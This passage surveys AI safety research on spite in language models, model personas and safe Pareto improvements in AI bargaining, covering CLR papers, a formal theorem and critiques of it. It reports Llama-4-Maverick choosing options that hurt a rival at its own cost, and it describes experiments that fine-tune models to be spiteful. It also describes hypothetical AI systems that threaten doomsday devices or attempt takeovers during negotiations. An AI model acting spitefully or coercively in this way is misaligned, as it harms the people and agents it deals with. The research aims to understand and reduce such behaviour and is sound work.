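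Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, came closer by giving eight language models choices that affected both their own points and a rival's. In one version, a model could take 5 points and leave the rival with 7, take 4 and leave it with 1, take 2 and leave it with −2, or lose 1 and leave it with −6. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that hurt the rival at its own expense, while Mistral-Small-3.2 stayed cooperative. The models had been told that they were in a 100-point evaluation and whether they were ahead or behind, so a model might have cut its rival's score because it took winning to be the task, rather than out of spite.

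### Spite in CLR's later research

Taylor's agenda described a more direct experiment, in which Maxime Riché fine-tuned a model to behave spitefully in simple versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and then checked whether the spite carried over to other settings. Another version trained the model to act on behalf of a spiteful user and then removed the user.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since moved from measuring such traits towards understanding how they emerge. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers "personas", or bundles of traits that tend to appear together, and puts more emphasis than before on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. It also includes suffering that an AI might cause outside any conflict. It keeps the main idea of the 2023 post, that if AI systems end up misaligned, indifference to people would be better than malice.

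The agenda therefore takes up the question, but mostly as part of a broader study of malicious characters. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a list of possible projects from February 2026, includes none explicitly about spite, but two of its questions bear on the 2023 post. The first is which traits go together under fine-tuning, which would show whether dark traits occur together in models as they do in humans. The second is whether heavy reinforcement learning erodes a persona, which matters because Macé and colleagues were counting on early influence to last.

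Warncke, Riché and Tan concede in *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) that enough optimization might produce traits that are useful for almost any goal, whatever persona a model started with. Spite could be one of these traits where it works as a commitment device, and a gentler starting persona would then give little protection.

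## Safe Pareto improvements: limiting the damage when bargaining fails

AI systems without spite can still make incompatible demands. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) leaves the demands as they are and makes the resulting bargaining failure less harmful. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would have used by default.

Suppose two countries are about to fight over a territory, and both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. They could instead hold a lottery that gives the first country the territory with the same probability, without having to agree on who deserves it. Each would have the same chance of getting the territory as in a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting.

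### The original idea and two gaps in it

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the idea grew out of *surrogate goals*, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work at CLR in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a 2017 blog post. An agent with a surrogate goal also cares about something of no real importance, and it gives in to threats against that thing at least as readily as to threats against what it originally valued. A threatener then has no reason to prefer threatening the original goal, and if it carries out a threat against the surrogate goal instead, the original goal is unharmed.

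Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a formal theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their setting, people send delegates to play a game for them and can't assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. They look for new instructions that leave everyone at least as well off however the delegates play. Nathaniel Sauerberg, who gave the first talk in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) series, looks for commitments that improve the game's payoffs but keep it strategically the same. Delegates who face the same strategic choices should make the same demands, so neither side loses bargaining power.

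This left two gaps. A game usually has many possible SPIs, and the parties may disagree about which to use. If one country accepts only the 60–40 lottery and the other insists on 50–50, they still fight. It was also unclear when an agent that does have probabilistic beliefs and maximizes its own expected payoff would adopt an SPI. Such an agent might fear that making failure less damaging would encourage the other side to demand more.

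In their AAMAS paper, which first appeared in 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues addressed both gaps. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explained the result less technically in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (July 2024).

### Programs that renegotiate

The paper uses *program games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators might get 2 each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player could submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. A player who switched to "always defect" would get 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

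Bargaining is harder, as the Scheduling Game showed. Call the two people Ann and Ben. Ann gets 3 from meeting in slot 1, and Ben gets 3 from slot 2. Each gets 1 from either of the other slots and nothing from a mismatch. Both demanded their favourite slot because each expected the other's program to yield, so they never met. DiGiovanni and colleagues allow for such mistaken expectations by requiring only that each program be the best choice given its owner's beliefs, a condition called *subjective equilibrium*.

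A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary "default" program and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It compares the improvements that the two programs propose on that outcome. If the proposals match, it plays its part of the improvement. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

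If Ann's and Ben's programs both replace a mismatch with slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of 0. Ann's program still demands slot 1 and gets it from any program that yields.

If Ben's program doesn't renegotiate or proposes something else, Ann's program acts as its default would have. If the proposals match, she does at least as well as she would have with the default. So using such a program never hurts her, as long as Ben's program doesn't treat hers more harshly just for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain of this, and that a player who is indifferent chooses to renegotiate.

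That deals with the incentive to renegotiate, but Ann and Ben still have to propose the same improvement. Ben might want a coin flip between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each of them on average. If Ann's program proposes slot 3 instead, the proposals don't match and there is no meeting.

### Sets of acceptable outcomes

The next step is to let each program specify a whole set of improvements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-efficient within the overlap. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands. Ann and Ben need to use the same rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to fight over which one, because they could reach the same outcomes under any rule by changing their sets.

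Suppose Ann accepts slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either person. Among these outcomes, Ann gets at most 3 and Ben at most 1. If Ben does the same with slot 2, the outcomes they both accept are worth at most 1 to each, and the best of these is slot 3. If Ben's program also accepts slot 1, they meet there and Ann gets 3. Accepting the larger set therefore protects Ann against failure, and she can still get her favourite outcome.

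But adding outcomes can also leave a person worse off. Suppose the only fallback Ann accepts is a coin flip between slot 1 and no meeting, worth 1.5 to her and 0.5 to Ben on average, and she considers adding slot 3. If Ben accepts only slot 3, adding it gets her 1 instead of 0. If he accepts both slot 3 and the coin flip, she gets 1.5 without adding slot 3. Adding it puts both outcomes in the overlap, and since neither is better for both people, the rule may pick slot 3, which gives her 1 instead of 1.5.

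Ann therefore needs a set that depends on Ben's program, so that she accepts slot 3 only when she would otherwise do worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this *conditional set-valued renegotiation*.

### What the theorem guarantees

The *Pareto meet minimum* (PMM) gives each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. Ann's worst efficient outcome is slot 2, which is worth 1 to her, and Ben's is slot 1, which is worth 1 to him. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), the same as the payoffs from slot 3.

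To guarantee these payoffs, each player adds certain outcomes to its set, called its *Pareto meet projection*. For player *i*, facing player *j*, the projection of an outcome *a* contains every possible outcome that meets two conditions:

- *j* gets exactly max(PMM*ⱼ*, *uⱼ*(*a*));
- *i* gets at least max(PMM*ᵢ*, *uᵢ*(*a*)).

Here *u*(*a*) is a player's payoff from *a*. In words, Ann is willing to raise Ben to his PMM payoff if he would otherwise get less, but no further, and she never accepts less than she would have got anyway.

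If the programs would have ended in a mismatch, Ann's projection contains the outcomes that give Ben exactly 1 and Ann between 1 and 3, and Ben's contains those that give Ann exactly 1 and Ben between 1 and 3. The only outcome in both gives each of them 1. If the programs would have ended with the coin flip worth 1.5 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben, the outcome in both projections gives Ann 1.5 and Ben 1, so Ben gains 0.5 and Ann loses nothing.

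A player *extends* its program by adding the projection of whatever outcome the program would otherwise have reached. The paper's main result, Theorem 3, concerns programs that are best by their owners' beliefs but leave somebody below the PMM. If every player extends its program, everyone gets at least the PMM, and the extended programs are still best by the same beliefs. The theorem has four assumptions:

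- Players are certain that a program which doesn't renegotiate treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
- Players are certain that nobody will punish an extension. The other side's set may gain outcomes from the projection, but it doesn't change in any other way.
- The shared rule is *transitive*: if the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice, the new choice is also at least as good for everyone.
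- The available actions are continuous, so that there is always something in the projection.

The players must also know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and be able to read them perfectly.

The proof again considers each program Ben might submit. If his program accepts nothing in Ann's projection, her extension changes nothing. If it accepts something in her projection and they had no agreement before, she gets an outcome at least as good as the default. If they already had an agreement, transitivity ensures that the new one is no worse for her. When both extend their programs, their projections must overlap at an outcome that each values at least as much as the PMM.

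This shows only that extending never hurts, so the guarantee holds only if players also extend when they are indifferent. A similar argument would show that Ann loses nothing by adding just her favourite outcome, slot 1, but if Ben added only slot 2, they would still fail to meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond that an indifferent player would reasonably prefer the larger set. This seems plausible, because if Ann faces a mismatch and sees any chance that Ben accepts part of her projection, she strictly gains by offering it.

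### How low the floor is

In the Scheduling Game, the theorem guarantees no more than the inefficient slot 3. Repeating the renegotiation doesn't reliably help. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, some beliefs satisfy their assumptions but leave the players only just above the PMM. Under those beliefs, each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, and so offers only a tiny improvement each time.

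The post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* uses the Costly War game to show why the floor is so low. Two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, can divide a territory worth 100 in any way they like. If they fail to agree, they fight, which leaves each with −50. Each nation's worst efficient outcome is to give up the whole territory and get 0, so the PMM is 0 for each. That is 50 better than war for each nation, but neither gets any of the 100 points they were bargaining over.

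Suppose they agree that a failed negotiation will lead to this outcome instead of war, and both bargain as they would have with war at stake. Nothing changes if they would have reached a deal, and both gain 50 if they would have fought. Because the fallback is no better for either nation than complete surrender, neither has a reason to reject a deal it would otherwise have taken. With a more generous fallback that gave each nation 50, Bobbesia would rather let the talks fail than accept a deal that gave it 40.

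The guarantee therefore rules out war if at least one side would rather surrender completely than fight. In Macé and colleagues' example of mutually assured destruction, the result rules out annihilation if both parties would rather yield to any demand than be destroyed.

Spite can undermine this condition, a possibility that neither the paper nor the post considers. Suppose each nation subtracts *s* times the other's payoff from its own, with *s* between 0 and 1. A nation that surrenders gets 0 while its rival gets 100, so it values that outcome at −100*s*. It values war at −50 + 50*s*, because the rival's loss of 50 now counts in its favor.

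| Spite (*s*) | Complete surrender (the PMM) | War | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | −20 | −40 | 40 |
| 1/3 | −33.3 | −33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | −50 | −25 | 25 |

From *s* = 1/3 upwards, war is no worse than surrender for either nation, so the guarantee no longer rules out war. The two projections then meet only at war. Both nations would still much prefer an even split, and they might agree on one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A spiteful driver who gets half a point of satisfaction from each point the other loses is past this threshold. Making bargaining failures less harmful may therefore depend on reducing spite.

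### Finnveden's objection

The most doubtful assumption is that nobody will punish an extension. DiGiovanni and colleagues argued that Ben seems to have no reason to respond to Ann's extension by narrowing his set, because the extension adds no outcome that is better for Ben and worse for Ann than the one they would have reached. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this overlooks how the extension changes Ben's incentives. Ann's program offers the fallback to any program that uses conditional set-valued renegotiation, however hard that program bargains, so Ben has little to lose by bargaining harder.

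In the Scheduling Game, suppose Ben's program would have accepted slot 1 because the alternative was no meeting. Ann would have got 3 and Ben 1. Once Ann extends her program, Ben's can refuse slot 1 and accept slot 3, which is also worth 1 to him. He loses nothing by refusing, and he might get slot 2 if Ann's program is more accommodating than he thought. Meanwhile, Ann's payoff falls from 3 to 1. If she can foresee this, she has a reason not to extend her program.

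Theorem 3 still holds, because it assumes the players are certain. Finnveden objects to the argument that sensible agents would be certain. Without that argument, the theorem gives much less reason to expect real agents to adopt these programs. The authors originally called their assumptions about beliefs mild, but the post has called them "arguably strong" since an edit in July 2026.

The proposed repair is for Ann to add the projection only if Ben's set is no narrower than it would have been without her extension. If Ben bargained harder because of the extension, he would lose the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this repair looks straightforward but has not yet checked it formally, and one author is not very confident that it works. The repair would also rely heavily on Ann's program being able to verify what Ben's would have done in a different situation. Programs in the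 model can do this, but real AI systems might not be able to.

James Faville and Finnveden raised the further concern that agents may avoid using detailed information about each other for fear of exploitation, as Soto argued about updatelessness. They might instead rely on something cruder, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, and an agent that doesn't use SPIs might bargain harder against those that do. A conditional offer wouldn't deter such an agent, since it has already given up the fallback.

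DiGiovanni and colleagues have not yet published a corrected paper, as far as the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications shows. The center's *Research* page lists a 2026 post about why an agent might expect to do better by opting out of SPIs. The post covers three obstacles: the incentive to make higher demands, the risk of signalling aggressiveness, and the problem of choosing between SPIs.

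### CLR's research agenda

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) sets out what CLR plans to do next. CLR thinks capable AI systems will probably use SPIs without any help, but that the systems or their developers might rule SPIs out by mistake. For instance, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Or developers might forbid a system from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

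Examples in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda also show how bad the outcome can be even after an "improvement". In one, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands but replace the doomsday device with ordinary attempts to take over. A commenter on the agenda asked for a list of scenarios in which SPIs should help, to make progress on them easier.

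Part of the theoretical work is about moral hazard. An SPI doesn't raise anyone's demands by itself, but an agent that expects failed bargaining to do less damage may choose higher demands to begin with. CLR is considering two conditions that could prevent this. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands the same as it would have if the other side had refused the SPI. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands the same as it would have if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known of a refusal in advance, meets the first condition but not the second. CLR doesn't yet know whether the second, stricter condition is necessary. It also wants to extend the results to cases where one agent commits first, which matters for commitment races.

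CLR also plans to test whether current language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, or make plain mistakes when reasoning about SPIs. The tests would start with chat conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. CLR expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much it can learn about future models from today's.

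This testing is at an early stage. In April 2026, the informal impression at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of context. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for the tests, next steps that build on the first attempts, and criteria for a clear failure. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, a benchmark of models' understanding of SPIs was still under construction, and a severe staff shortage was holding the work back. CLR ran an online course in August partly to find potential hires.

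Macé does not appear to be involved in this agenda. DiGiovanni leads it, and it cites Macé's 2024 post but does not list him in the acknowledgments. His other 2025 paper with CLR colleagues, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, is about how to make moral decisions when the long-run consequences are too uncertain to compare.
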